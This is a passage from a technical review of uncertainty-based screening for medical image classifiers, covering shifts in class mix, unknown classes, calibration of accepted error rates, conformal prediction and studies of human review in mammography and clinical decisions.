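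The retinopathy test by Band and colleagues measures only how well uncertainty ranks the images, because it refers a fixed share of them at each site and so resets the cutoff. A clinic could do the same by reviewing the most uncertain 5% of each day's images. This keeps the workload steady, but the clinic would still review only 5% if errors became four times as common.

### A changed mix of classes

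If the classes become more or less common but the images within each class stay the same, the change can't be detected from a single image. The sampled networks therefore return the same interval for a given image as they did before. That interval can now be wrong, because the correct class probability depends on how common the class is.

If π is the old share of a class and π′ the new one, the odds for an image change by a constant factor:

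new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Oedema appears in 2.2% of the NIH test radiographs and 16.8% of the Stanford ones, which makes the factor 8.9. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are correct at the NIH, and it gives a radiograph an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. If only the mix of classes had changed, the correct interval at Stanford would run from 0.32 to 0.69, entirely above the original. An operator who knows the new class shares can multiply each sampled network's odds by the factor and recalculate the interval, but the result is correct only if the images within each class are unchanged.

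The share of oedema cases detected depends only on the radiographs that show oedema, so a higher proportion of these at Stanford would not by itself change it. The Stanford radiographs or their labels must also differ from the NIH ones. The X-rays passed through the patient from front to back in 84% of the Stanford images with a recorded view, compared with 38% of the NIH images. An automated search of written reports produced the NIH labels, while several radiologists agreed on the Stanford ones.

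### Objects of an unknown class

When an object belongs to a class that was not in the training data, every answer is wrong, so the catch rate is the share of these objects that the screen flags. The interval may widen if the object resembles several classes and the sampled networks weight those resemblances differently. It may stay narrow if the object shares its most prominent features with one class. For example, sampled networks trained on cars and horses but not lorries might all classify a lorry as a car because it has wheels and windows.

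Ovadia and colleagues trained LeNet on the MNIST digits and then gave it pictures of letters. Most methods they tested assigned high probabilities to digits. Variational inference was the least confident, which is encouraging for the Klagenfurt screen because it used the same network and the same general method. This advantage did not carry over to larger networks, and on ImageNet they found variational inference difficult to get working.

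In *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Agnostophilic Approaches*, McDougall, Rauchas and Rafe (2025) tried to make Bayesian networks recognise unknown classes. They wanted a clear gap between the probabilities for known and unknown classes, so that a cutoff could separate them. They trained on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the other three as unknowns. They also tried images of digits, clothing and Japanese characters. For CIFAR-10, they suggest flagging any answer with a probability below 70%.

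The illustrations include both wide and narrow intervals. For an image of a ship, a class the network had never learned, the sampled probabilities varied widely for several classes and all stayed below 0.6. For an unfamiliar handwritten "5", the final network gave narrow ranges that only just reached 0.5. The 70% cutoff would flag both images. The overlap rule would probably flag the ship, but it could accept the "5" if the leading class's narrow range lay above all the others. In that case, the low average probability would be a better warning than the spread.

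These results are probably better than an operator should expect. McDougall and colleagues adjusted the number of layers and the use of dropout after checking how the network responded to the unknown classes, but an operator cannot tune a network on objects nobody has anticipated. They report an average accuracy of 86.5% across their mixed tests, but do not report separate catch and false alarm rates. Their main charts show the average probability for each class, and an average below 70% does not mean that every unknown object falls below the cutoff. Images deliberately altered to mislead a classifier can also defeat this kind of screen.

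### Monitoring the share flagged

Correct labels often arrive late or never, but an operator can count flags every day. Suppose a screen normally flags 4% of images. In a week with 1,000 images, the count would usually fall between 28 and 52 by chance alone. A count of 120 means that something has changed, even if nobody has labelled any images. The lung nodule screen that flagged 10% of one collection and 27% of another would have given such a warning on its first busy day.

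The results of Kompa and colleagues support such monitoring. When they shifted digits sideways, the average size of the label sets from variational inference had a correlation of 0.9 with the amount of shift. But they moved every digit in a test set by the same distance. One dirty camera among 20 would affect only 5% of the images, and the overall average might hardly change. Counting flags separately for each camera, scanner or clinic makes such a fault easier to find.

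The share of images flagged can rise for different reasons. If the screen flags 20% of melanomas and 5% of naevi, it will flag a larger share of images when melanomas become more common among the patients, even if the classifier is as reliable as before. A fall in the share also needs investigating, because the screen flags fewer images when the sampled networks extrapolate in the same way.

The hypothetical weeks below have 1,000 images each. In the last week, 50 images show a new kind of object, which the count can miss because all the sampled networks agree on how to classify it.

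| Week | Flagged | Wrong and flagged | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Dirty lens | 120 | 70 | 15 |
| New object, narrow intervals | 38 | 19 | 55 |

The dirty lens triples the number of flags. The new object causes a far larger number of confident errors, but the number of flags stays within its usual range. Checking the flagged images would not reveal the problem either, since half of them are misclassified in both the usual week and the week with the new object.

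Finding new confident errors requires labeling a random sample of the accepted images. A sample of 100 would contain three or more errors less than 2% of the time in a usual week, but about 93% of the time in the week with the new object.

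## Choosing a threshold with a bound on accepted errors

An operator can also use labelled images kept out of training, usually called calibration images, to choose a credible level that keeps the accepted error rate below a target with a stated confidence. The credible level alone does not determine the accepted error rate, which ranged from 0.08% to 6.4% at the 95% level in the Klagenfurt tests. The guarantee from calibration images holds even if the approximate posterior distribution is poor, because it depends only on counts of right and wrong answers.

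### The procedure

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought this idea to deep networks. The version below uses a fixed list of candidates:

1. Choose a target α for the accepted error rate, such as 2%, and a chance δ that the guarantee fails, such as 5%.
2. Before looking at any calibration labels, write down K candidate settings. These can be credible levels, width cutoffs or cutoffs on any other score.
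3. For each candidate, count the accepted calibration images, m, and the wrong answers among them, e.
4. For each candidate, compute an upper bound b on the accepted error rate.
5. Of the candidates with b ≤ α, keep the one that accepts the most images. If there are none, flag every image.

The bound is a one-sided version of the exact binomial interval. It is the value of b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ [m! / (j! (m − j)!)] bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ/K

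If the true accepted error rate were b, the probability of e or fewer errors would be only δ/K. Dividing δ by K, known as the Bonferroni correction, accounts for the K attempts. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ.

In this invented example, an operator tests five credible levels on 2,000 calibration images, with a target of 2% and δ = 5%:

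| Credible level | Accepted | Wrong and accepted | Observed rate | Bound, corrected for five candidates | Bound, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,760 | 44 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1,640 | 22 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 1,540 | 16 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 1,380 | 9 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 5 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

The operator chooses the 95% level, which accepts 77% of the images. The 90% level has an observed error rate well below the target, but its corrected bound is too high.

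If no bound is used, the loosest setting whose observed error rate meets the target can exceed that target on new examples. Zhou and Wang (2026) found this in 49% to 73% of trials in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, using simulations with 200 calibration examples and a 5% target. It happens because this method picks a setting right at the limit and favours settings whose observed error rates were low by chance. With the exact binomial bound, the error rate never exceeded the target in these simulations, but the screen accepted fewer than 1% of the examples.

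Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sorts the calibration images by confidence, searches for the cutoff by binary search, and divides δ by the number of search steps, which is 13 for 5,000 images. The proof assumes that each cutoff is fixed in advance, but the search chooses later cutoffs based on the errors it counted at earlier ones. Using a list of cutoffs fixed beforehand avoids this weakness.

Geifman and El-Yaniv still got good results using the highest softmax probability as the score and setting δ at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, with a target error rate of 1%, a 16-layer network with 93.5% accuracy accepted 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, with a target of 5%, a ResNet-50 accepted 48.8% of the images and got 4.7% of those wrong. The guarantee holds for any score, but a better score lets the network accept more images. When 60% of the ImageNet images were accepted,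 the error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the variance across dropout passes.

### Testing the candidates in order

*Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), generalizes the procedure. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the target. Any method that limits the chance of even one false rejection can replace the Bonferroni correction.

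One such method is fixed-sequence testing. The operator fixes an order in advance, normally from the strictest candidate to the loosest, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. No correction is needed because the guarantee fails only if the first candidate in the sequence that truly exceeds the target passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. In the example, the levels from 99.9% down to 90% pass with the uncorrected bounds and 80% fails, so the operator can use the 90% level and accept 82% of the images instead of 77%.

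The sequence should not start with too strict a setting. Passing a 2% test takes at least 149 accepted calibration images, even with no errors, so starting with a setting that accepts only 100 would end the search at the first test.

The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues also works with several settings and several targets at once. An operator could test pairs of a credible level and a width cutoff, or require both a low accepted error rate and a low rate of missed melanomas. A pair then passes only if it meets every target.

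Credible intervals add a complication because they depend on random draws of the weights. If the screen draws new weights for every image, the guarantee applies to the error rate averaged over those draws. If it reuses a fixed bank of draws, the operator must calibrate with that bank. Replacing the bank creates a new rule, which needs a new calibration.

### How many labelled images it takes

If the accepted error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors among m accepted images would be 0.99ᵐ. This falls below 5% when

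m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

So it takes 299 accepted images without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the accepted error rate is below 1%. For 0.1% it takes 2,995. Every error adds to the requirement:

| Errors among accepted images | Images needed to show a rate below 1% | Images needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
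| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

These figures are for a single candidate. With the Bonferroni correction for five, the 299 becomes 459.

These sample sizes are also minimums, and a good screen can easily fail the test when the sample is that small. If the true error rate among accepted images is 0.5%, half the target, a sample of 299 will contain no errors only 22% of the time. With 1,200 accepted images, the operator can allow up to six errors, and the same screen passes about 61% of the time.

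Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative to the exact bound, is simpler but much looser. Zhou and Wang calculate that, with no errors among the accepted examples and a correction for 200 candidates, meeting a 5% target takes 149 accepted examples with the exact bound and 1,520 with Hoeffding's.

Showing that the screen catches nearly all errors is far harder, because only the classifier's wrong answers count as evidence. To show that the screen catches at least 99% of errors, the operator needs 299 errors, and the screen must catch every one. If 1% of the classifier's answers are wrong, finding that many errors takes about 30,000 labelled images. Showing a catch rate of at least 90% takes 29 errors, again all caught, or about 2,900 images. Few medical collections are large enough to support the 99% claim, so operators will more often be able to guarantee the accepted error rate.

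However, that guarantee can hold even when the screen contributes little. A classifier that is wrong on 0.8% of all images meets a 1% target with no screen. The operator should therefore state the error rate without the screen next to the bound.

### ShiftGuard

The November 2026 study *ShiftGuard* tested this procedure with few labels. Gogulapati compared five scores from the ResNet-18 that misclassified 708 CIFAR-10 test images: the highest softmax probability, entropy, the distance from the predicted class's average features, a combination of the first two, and a combination of all three. The five scores, with 21 cutoffs each and three sizes of calibration set, gave 315 rules, and the correction covered all of them. The table gives the share of test images accepted at a 5% target.

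| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Highest softmax probability | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| All three combined | None certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Distance | None certified | None certified | 62.0% |

With 1,000 calibration images, the entropy rule accepted 8,482 test images, of which the classifier got 174 (2.05%) wrong. The rule caught 75% of the classifier's errors and flagged 10.6% of its correct answers. The accepted error rate was less than half the target, partly because of the large correction for choosing among 315 candidates. The rule had accepted 846 calibration images with 15 errors, which gives an upper bound on the error rate of 2.7% for a single candidate but 4.0% after the correction.

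The correction also explains the failures with 250 images. With it, a rule needs at least 171 accepted images to pass if none are wrong, or about 220 if one is. The entropy rule accepted roughly 177 of the 250, so none of those can have been wrong. The distance score is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When it accepted 70% of the test images, 2.2% of the accepted images were wrong, so it was very unlikely to accept 171 without an error.

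Gogulapati also tried a 10% target, which the classifier would have met without a screen.

The study covers one training run of one network on one dataset, with no shifted images despite its name. It shows how many labels the procedure needs, but it did not test Bayesian intervals, so it does not show how many images an interval rule would accept. A researcher could find out by adding credible levels to the list of candidates.

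### Sets of labels as flags

Conformal prediction also uses calibration images, but it returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. A common version takes three steps. To get sets that contain the true label at least 90% of the time, with 999 calibration images:

1. For each calibration image, compute 1 minus the class probability of the true label.
2. Sort the results and take the 900th smallest, since 0.90 × (999 + 1) = 900.
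3. For a new image, include every label for which 1 minus the class probability is no larger than this value.

If the 900th value is 0.80, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.20. For the skin lesion with average probabilities of 0.72 for melanoma, 0.24 for naevus and 0.04 for keratosis, the set is "melanoma or naevus".

A set with more than one label can serve as a flag. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes accepting the classifier's answer if the set has exactly one label and otherwise passing the image to a human expert. The set may also help the reviewer. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) notes that a set of two labels narrows the diagnosis when there are seven possible skin conditions, but not when there are only two possible labels.

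The chosen rate applies to all sets together, not to the accepted answers. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) worked out the difference for two classes in *Classification with Reject Option*. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong. If a share ε of all sets miss the true label, the error rate among sets with one label is therefore

(ε − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one label

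Suppose 5% of the sets miss the true label, none are empty and 60% have one label. If there are only two classes, the error rate among accepted images is 0.05/0.60, or 8.3%. With more classes, sets with several labels can also miss the true label, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) advises against using conformal sets to select reliable answers, because the method doesn't control the accuracy of sets with one label. The formula partly answers this objection by letting an operator estimate the accepted error rate from the set sizes. But the operator still can't choose that rate in advance, as they can with a certified threshold.

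The problem is clearest with an accurate classifier. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026), one conformal method assigned more than one label to only ten of 17,778 organ scans. Its label sets contained the true label for 93.2% of all the scans, because the classifier's top answer was already right about that often. Flagging the scans with more than one label would have missed almost all of the roughly 1,200 errors.

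### Conformal and credible sets on unfamiliar images

A Bayesian classifier can produce a set of labels without calibration images. It adds classes to the set, most probable first, until their probabilities total, say, 95%, as Kompa and colleagues did with rotated digits. Researchers call this a credible set, although building it doesn't involve credible intervals.

In *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage*, Scemama and Kapusta (2023) compared credible and conformal sets for the same networks. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in five ways and used 1,000 images for calibration. At the 95% level, they found the following on the calibration images:

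| Method | Credible sets that contain the true label | Average labels, credible set | Average labels, conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 88% | 1.38 | 2.12 |
| Ensemble | 95% | 1.76 | 1.72 |
| Variational inference | 99% | 2.97 | 1.85 |
| Sampling with small batches of data | 99% | 2.82 | 1.80 |
| Laplace approximation | 99% | 4.96 | 2.06 |

The ordinary network was overconfident, so its credible sets were too small and the conformal method enlarged them. Variational inference, sampling and the Laplace approximation were underconfident, so the conformal method removed labels from their sets until the sets contained the true label about 95% of the time.

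The same conformal adjustment is applied to unfamiliar images, where it may be wrong. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, conformal sets contained the true label about 20 percentage points less often than credible sets with sampling, and about 10 points less often with variational inference. Scemama and Kapusta found the same pattern in scans of 11 organs, with networks trained on one view of the body and tested on another. There, conformal adjustment lowered how often sets contained the true label by about 21 points with sampling, but one version raised it by about 10 points for the ordinary network.

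Credible sets have an advantage only because they are larger on all images, including familiar ones, so they aren't necessarily the better flag. An average of 4.96 labels out of ten means that at least 44% of the calibration images had more than one label in their credible set, and a reviewer would have to check all of them. An operator willing to accept extra reviews can flag an image if either set has more than one label, which catches every error that either set would catch alone.

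### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits the error rate across accepted images, not the chance of error on a particular image. That rate can be below 1% even if the classifier is wrong half the time on some subgroup of them. Conformal sets have the same limitation, but people often mistake the chosen rate for the chance that one specific set is right, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) discusses. Better calibration cannot fully solve this. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that no method can guarantee an exact rate for every individual image from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. The guarantee also holds with only 95% confidence, so if many hospitals calibrate their own screens, up to one in 20 may get a threshold that misses its target.

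The guarantee doesn't cover each class separately either. Mehrtens and colleagues applied conformal prediction to photographs of seven skin conditions. The prediction sets met the target overall, but they contained the true label more often than the target for naevi and less often for every other class, including melanoma.

The remedy is to test each important class separately. To show that the screen accepts a wrong label for fewer than 1% of melanomas, the operator must test 299 melanomas and find no such error. If 5% of lesions are melanomas, a random sample would need about 6,000 images to include that many, but the operator can also take melanomas from an archive if they resemble those the clinic will see. For classes with too few images, *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) offers a compromise that guarantees a weighted average of coverage across classes or groups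 of classes, so that common classes need not dominate. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) takes a stricter approach and escalates every case in a class if no threshold passes for that class.

The bound's largest limitation is that it may not hold when the images change, because the calculation assumes that calibration images and future images come from the same source. In another simulation, Zhou and Wang calibrated on three groups of examples and tested on three others. With a 10% target and δ = 10%, the exact bound failed in 27% of trials, compared with none when they mixed the groups. Calculating a threshold for each group and using the strictest reduced the failures to 1% but cut the share of examples accepted from 62% to 2%. They also tested a detector of AI-generated images with a target of 20%. Its error rate among accepted images was at most 2% for the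 two easiest image generators and 23% to 30% for two of the harder ones.

Cutoffs set on one collection of images can also send reviewers too many images from another. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) set cutoffs on one collection of ultrasound images that sent 31% of them to a radiologist. The same cutoffs sent a radiologist 84% of the images in another collection.

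New calibration images can restore the guarantee. When Mehrtens and colleagues tested a tumour classifier on tissue from two clinics whose images it had not been trained on, its conformal sets no longer met their target. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from those clinics fixed this. Changing only the proportion of tumour images also broke the guarantee, so a clinic may need to recalibrate when its mix of patients changes, even if its equipment stays the same.

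## Human review and automatic fallback for flagged images

The guarantees from calibration images cover only the answers the screen accepts. A flagged image still needs an answer, either from a reviewer or from an automatic fallback. Flagging prevents harm only if that answer is better than the classifier's.

### Errors of the whole system

A wrong answer can survive because the screen accepted it or because the reviewer failed to correct it. The reviewer can also create one by overturning an answer that was correct. The total is therefore

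final errors = confident errors + flagged wrong answers left wrong + flagged correct answers overturned

Suppose a hospital's classifier processes 1,000 images a day and gets 50 wrong. The screen flags 40 of the wrong answers and 100 of the correct ones. The results for two invented reviewers are:

| | Confident errors | Wrong answers left wrong | Correct answers overturned | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
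| Skilled reviewer | 10 | 4 of 40 | 5 of 100 | 19 |
| Weak reviewer | 10 | 16 of 40 | 30 of 100 | 56 |

The weak reviewer leaves the hospital worse off than it would be with no screen, because this reviewer gets 46 of the 140 flagged images wrong, while the classifier got 40 wrong. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer's error rate on flagged images is below the classifier's error rate on those images, which is the flag precision (29% here).

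A reviewer can easily make fewer errors than the classifier on flagged images when the flag precision is high, but this can be hard when the classifier is accurate. In the earlier table that applied the CIFAR-10 rates to a classifier with a 1% error rate, the screen flagged 2,654 of 10,000 images, and the classifier was wrong on only 80 of them. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time would get about 133 of the flagged images wrong. Adding the 20 confident errors that the screen did not flag brings the total to about 153, compared with 100 without the screen.

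A hospital should measure its reviewers' accuracy on a sample of flagged images with known diagnoses, including images that the classifier got right. Their usual accuracy is the wrong figure to use because many flagged images are blurred or ambiguous, and people find those difficult too.

### When there are more flags than reviews

Now suppose the skilled reviewer has time for only 60 images a day, and the hospital uses the classifier's answer for any flagged image that nobody reviews. The outcome depends on how the hospital chooses the 60:

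| Policy | Flagged wrong answers reviewed | Final errors |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 140 (not possible in the time) | 40 | 19 |
| Review the first 60 to arrive | About 17 | About 37 |
| Review the 60 with the highest implied error chance | 28 | About 26 |
| Rush through all 140 | 40 | 32 |

The third row assumes that the ranking puts 28 of the 40 wrong answers among the top 60. The last row assumes that rushing makes the reviewer miss 30% of the wrong answers instead of 10%, and overturn 10% of the correct ones instead of 5%. Under these assumptions, reviewing the top 60 images carefully leaves fewer errors than rushing through 140.

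The overlap rule gives only a yes or a no, so the hospital also needs a score, such as the averaged class probability, to choose the 60. Keeping the other 80 images for the next day instead would increase the backlog by 80 a day. Some flagged images don't need an expert. If a photograph is out of focus, a technician can retake it while the patient is still in the room.

When the number of reviews is fixed, the review cost in Chow's rule is mainly the benefit lost by not reviewing another image.

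### Early referral studies

The first large tests of this approach in medicine measured the network's accuracy but not that of the people reviewing the referred images. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy on 35,126 retinal photographs and tested it on 53,576 others. They ranked the photographs by the standard deviation of the class probability across dropout passes. The network classified about 87% of all the photographs correctly, and at least 90% of those left after it referred the most uncertain 20%. For moderate or worse disease, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.927 to 0.947.

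Nobody read the referred photographs, but an eye doctor who got fewer than 25% of them wrong would have improved the system. Out of 1,000 photographs, the network would get about 130 wrong. At most 80 of those errors would be among the 800 photographs it kept, so at least 50 would be among the 200 it referred, an error rate of at least 25%. Leibig and colleagues also found that referral based on the ordinary softmax output gave no consistent improvement, although later benchmarks produced more favourable results for softmax.

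In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019) simulated human review of uncertain images. Their network sorted skin photographs into seven types of lesion, using a collection of 10,015 images. Averaging ten dropout passes raised its accuracy from 81.4% to 83.6%. They then simulated referring the images whose averaged prediction had the highest entropy to a dermatologist, whose accuracy they assumed to be between 60% and 80% based on earlier studies. Overall accuracy reached almost 90% when an 80% accurate dermatologist reviewed about 35% of the images, but referring images to a 60% accurate dermatologist gave worse results than using the network alone.

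The network tested by Mobiny and colleagues misclassified 16.4% of all images when used alone. When it referred 40% of the images, it classified 95% of the rest correctly, so its errors on those made up 3% of all images. The remaining errors, 13.4% of all images, were in the referred group, which gives an error rate of about 34% there. A dermatologist therefore needs to be right on more than 66% of the referred images to help. Mobiny and colleagues assumed that a dermatologist would be equally accurate on easy and hard images. If a dermatologist with 80% accuracy overall were right on only 66% of the referred images, referral would bring no gain.

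Referral also failed for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common lesions in the collection. The network was not reliably more uncertain when it misclassified melanomas than when it classified them correctly, so referring the uncertain images did not improve its accuracy on the rest.

### Mammography: letting AI decide only when certain

The largest tests of dividing image review between AI and people have been in breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. In a study published in August 2025, Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands studied the effect of letting AI decide whenever it was certain and leaving the rest to two radiologists.

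*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of a hybrid strategy on 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women. Researchers chose the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. Radiologists would have had to do 61.9% of the usual reading. The strategy would have led to 23.6 recalls for further tests per 1,000 women, compared with 23.9 under ordinary double reading, and detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The AI's area under the ROC curve for detecting cancer was 0.96 when its predictions were certain and 0.87 when they were uncertain.

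The study by Verboom and colleagues is good evidence for sorting mammograms by confidence, but it doesn't test credible intervals. HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025) reports that they tried eight measures of uncertainty and selected the entropy of the mean score for the most suspicious region. With only two outcomes, this entropy depends only on the mean, so the rule ignores the spread of the scores and is closer to Chow's rule than to the overlap rule.

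The strategy would have missed one cancer that the radiologists had found, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts of a 52-year-old woman. The two original readers had disagreed about it. AI alone would have decided about 19% of the recalls. Verboom suggested that women might find the strategy more acceptable if radiologists checked those recalls too.

The study was a simulation that combined the AI's decisions with readings radiologists had made between 2003 and 2018, when they did not know which mammograms an AI would find difficult. In practice, radiologists would see only the uncertain mammograms and would know why. The saving may also differ elsewhere, and Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably not carry over to countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

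### Prospective trials

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a trial in Córdoba, Spain, that tested a similar division of work on current patients. The trial included 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Each woman's images went through both standard double reading and a strategy in which AI cleared the low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. It also recalled 14.8% more women, an increase too large to meet the trial's criterion for noninferiority.

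The software sorted the examinations by risk of cancer rather than uncertainty. It could clear a woman without a radiologist, but it could not recall her on its own. Two people therefore reviewed any false alarm before it affected a patient, while nobody reviewed a confident "normal". ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. In ten of those 11 cases, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer.

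Sweden's MASAI trial randomised more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read low-risk mammograms and two read the others. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds with AI, compared with 1.76 without it. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that one of the trial's researchers said the results do not support replacing radiologists. Because MASAI sorted mammograms by risk, it does not show how well uncertainty would select the ones that people need to read.

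### Correct answers that reviewers overturn

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), a British study, measured how often reviewers reject a correct warning. It replaced the second human reader with Google's AI in past examinations of 45,602 women. If the AI and the first reader disagreed, a pair of readers made the final decision. At one of the two screening centres, a pair also checked every recall on which the AI and the first reader agreed. Twenty-two readers took part in these reviews, known as arbitration.

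Arbitration removed most of the false alarms. Before arbitration, at least one reader or the AI would have recalled 11.8% of the women without cancer. Afterwards the figure was 3.2%, or nearly 3,900 fewer women. But the pairs also overruled 93 correct AI recalls. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, and the other 80 appeared before the next screening round or were detected in it.

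Some of the 93 decisions were understandable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer had a known location. In another 24, though, it had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else. Recalls by the AI or the first reader included about a third of the cancers that would otherwise have appeared later, but fewer than a tenth remained after arbitration. A better detector would have done little for these women unless it also gave the reviewers a reason to trust its results.

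The study also shows that a screen can shift some of the work to arbitration. The AI halved the number of ordinary readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, as Warren and colleagues assumed, the net saving in reading time is 40%.

### How people respond to a flag

Simulations such as Verboom's assume that a reviewer who receives a flagged case will decide as if no AI were involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. They made some of these choices without AI. For the rest, half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, and the other half saw the message "the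 model defers to you" in place of any prediction the system withheld.

The results below cover only the conditions for which the system withheld its prediction or, without that safeguard, showed it:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

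Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians.

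The experiment's design favored the screen because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. As a result, 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. In the Klagenfurt tests, flag precision never exceeded 44%. Clinicians who often saw easy cases flagged might learn to ignore the flags.

If a system hides only some of its answers, the safest message is probably the name of the condition followed by a request for a fresh decision on it, such as "Heart failure: not assessed. Please decide." Jabbour and colleagues did not compare messages, so a hospital would have to test the wording on its own staff.

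### How people respond when there is no flag

If doctors look at every image and the screen only marks the doubtful ones, they may pay less attention to unmarked images. In the worked example, suppose doctors would notice six of the ten confident errors without the screen, but only three with it because the absence of a flag reassures them. The screen would then cause them to miss three more errors, all in images it failed to flag.

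No experiment described here directly tested how the absence of a flag affects reviewers, but studies of displayed confidence suggest that it could make them rely too much on the AI. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) gave 28 health professionals AI advice on breast cancer. High confidence scores increased their trust but led them to rely on the advice too much, which lowered their diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made them slower and more cautious.

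Showing reviewers an uncertainty score does not necessarily stop them from accepting wrong predictions. In a user study from *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts saw blood cell images with the AI's prediction and its uncertainty. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the display itself was misleading.

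One precaution is to have the doctor record an answer before seeing the AI's. Another is to mix in some accepted images with known diagnoses and check whether the doctor still finds the errors.

### Numbers, histograms or a plain flag

A credible interval contains more information than a flag, but a reviewer has to interpret it. The closest test of showing people the spread of a class probability used a pharmacy task. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists were asked to check whether the pills in a photograph matched a prescription. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw a histogram of 50 class probabilities from a ResNet-34 with dropout.

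| | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| AI rightly accepts the pills | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI rightly rejects the pills | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI wrongly rejects the pills | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| AI wrongly accepts the pills | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The figures are the shares of correct decisions. Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from advice to accept the wrong drug, the most dangerous kind of error. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so each group made 30 of these decisions, and the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is 25 correct decisions instead of 23. The better-supported result is that the histogram made pharmacists reject more pills, both rightly and wrongly. The researchers had also lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79% so that pharmacists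 would see enough errors, which could make any warning more useful than it would be in a real pharmacy.

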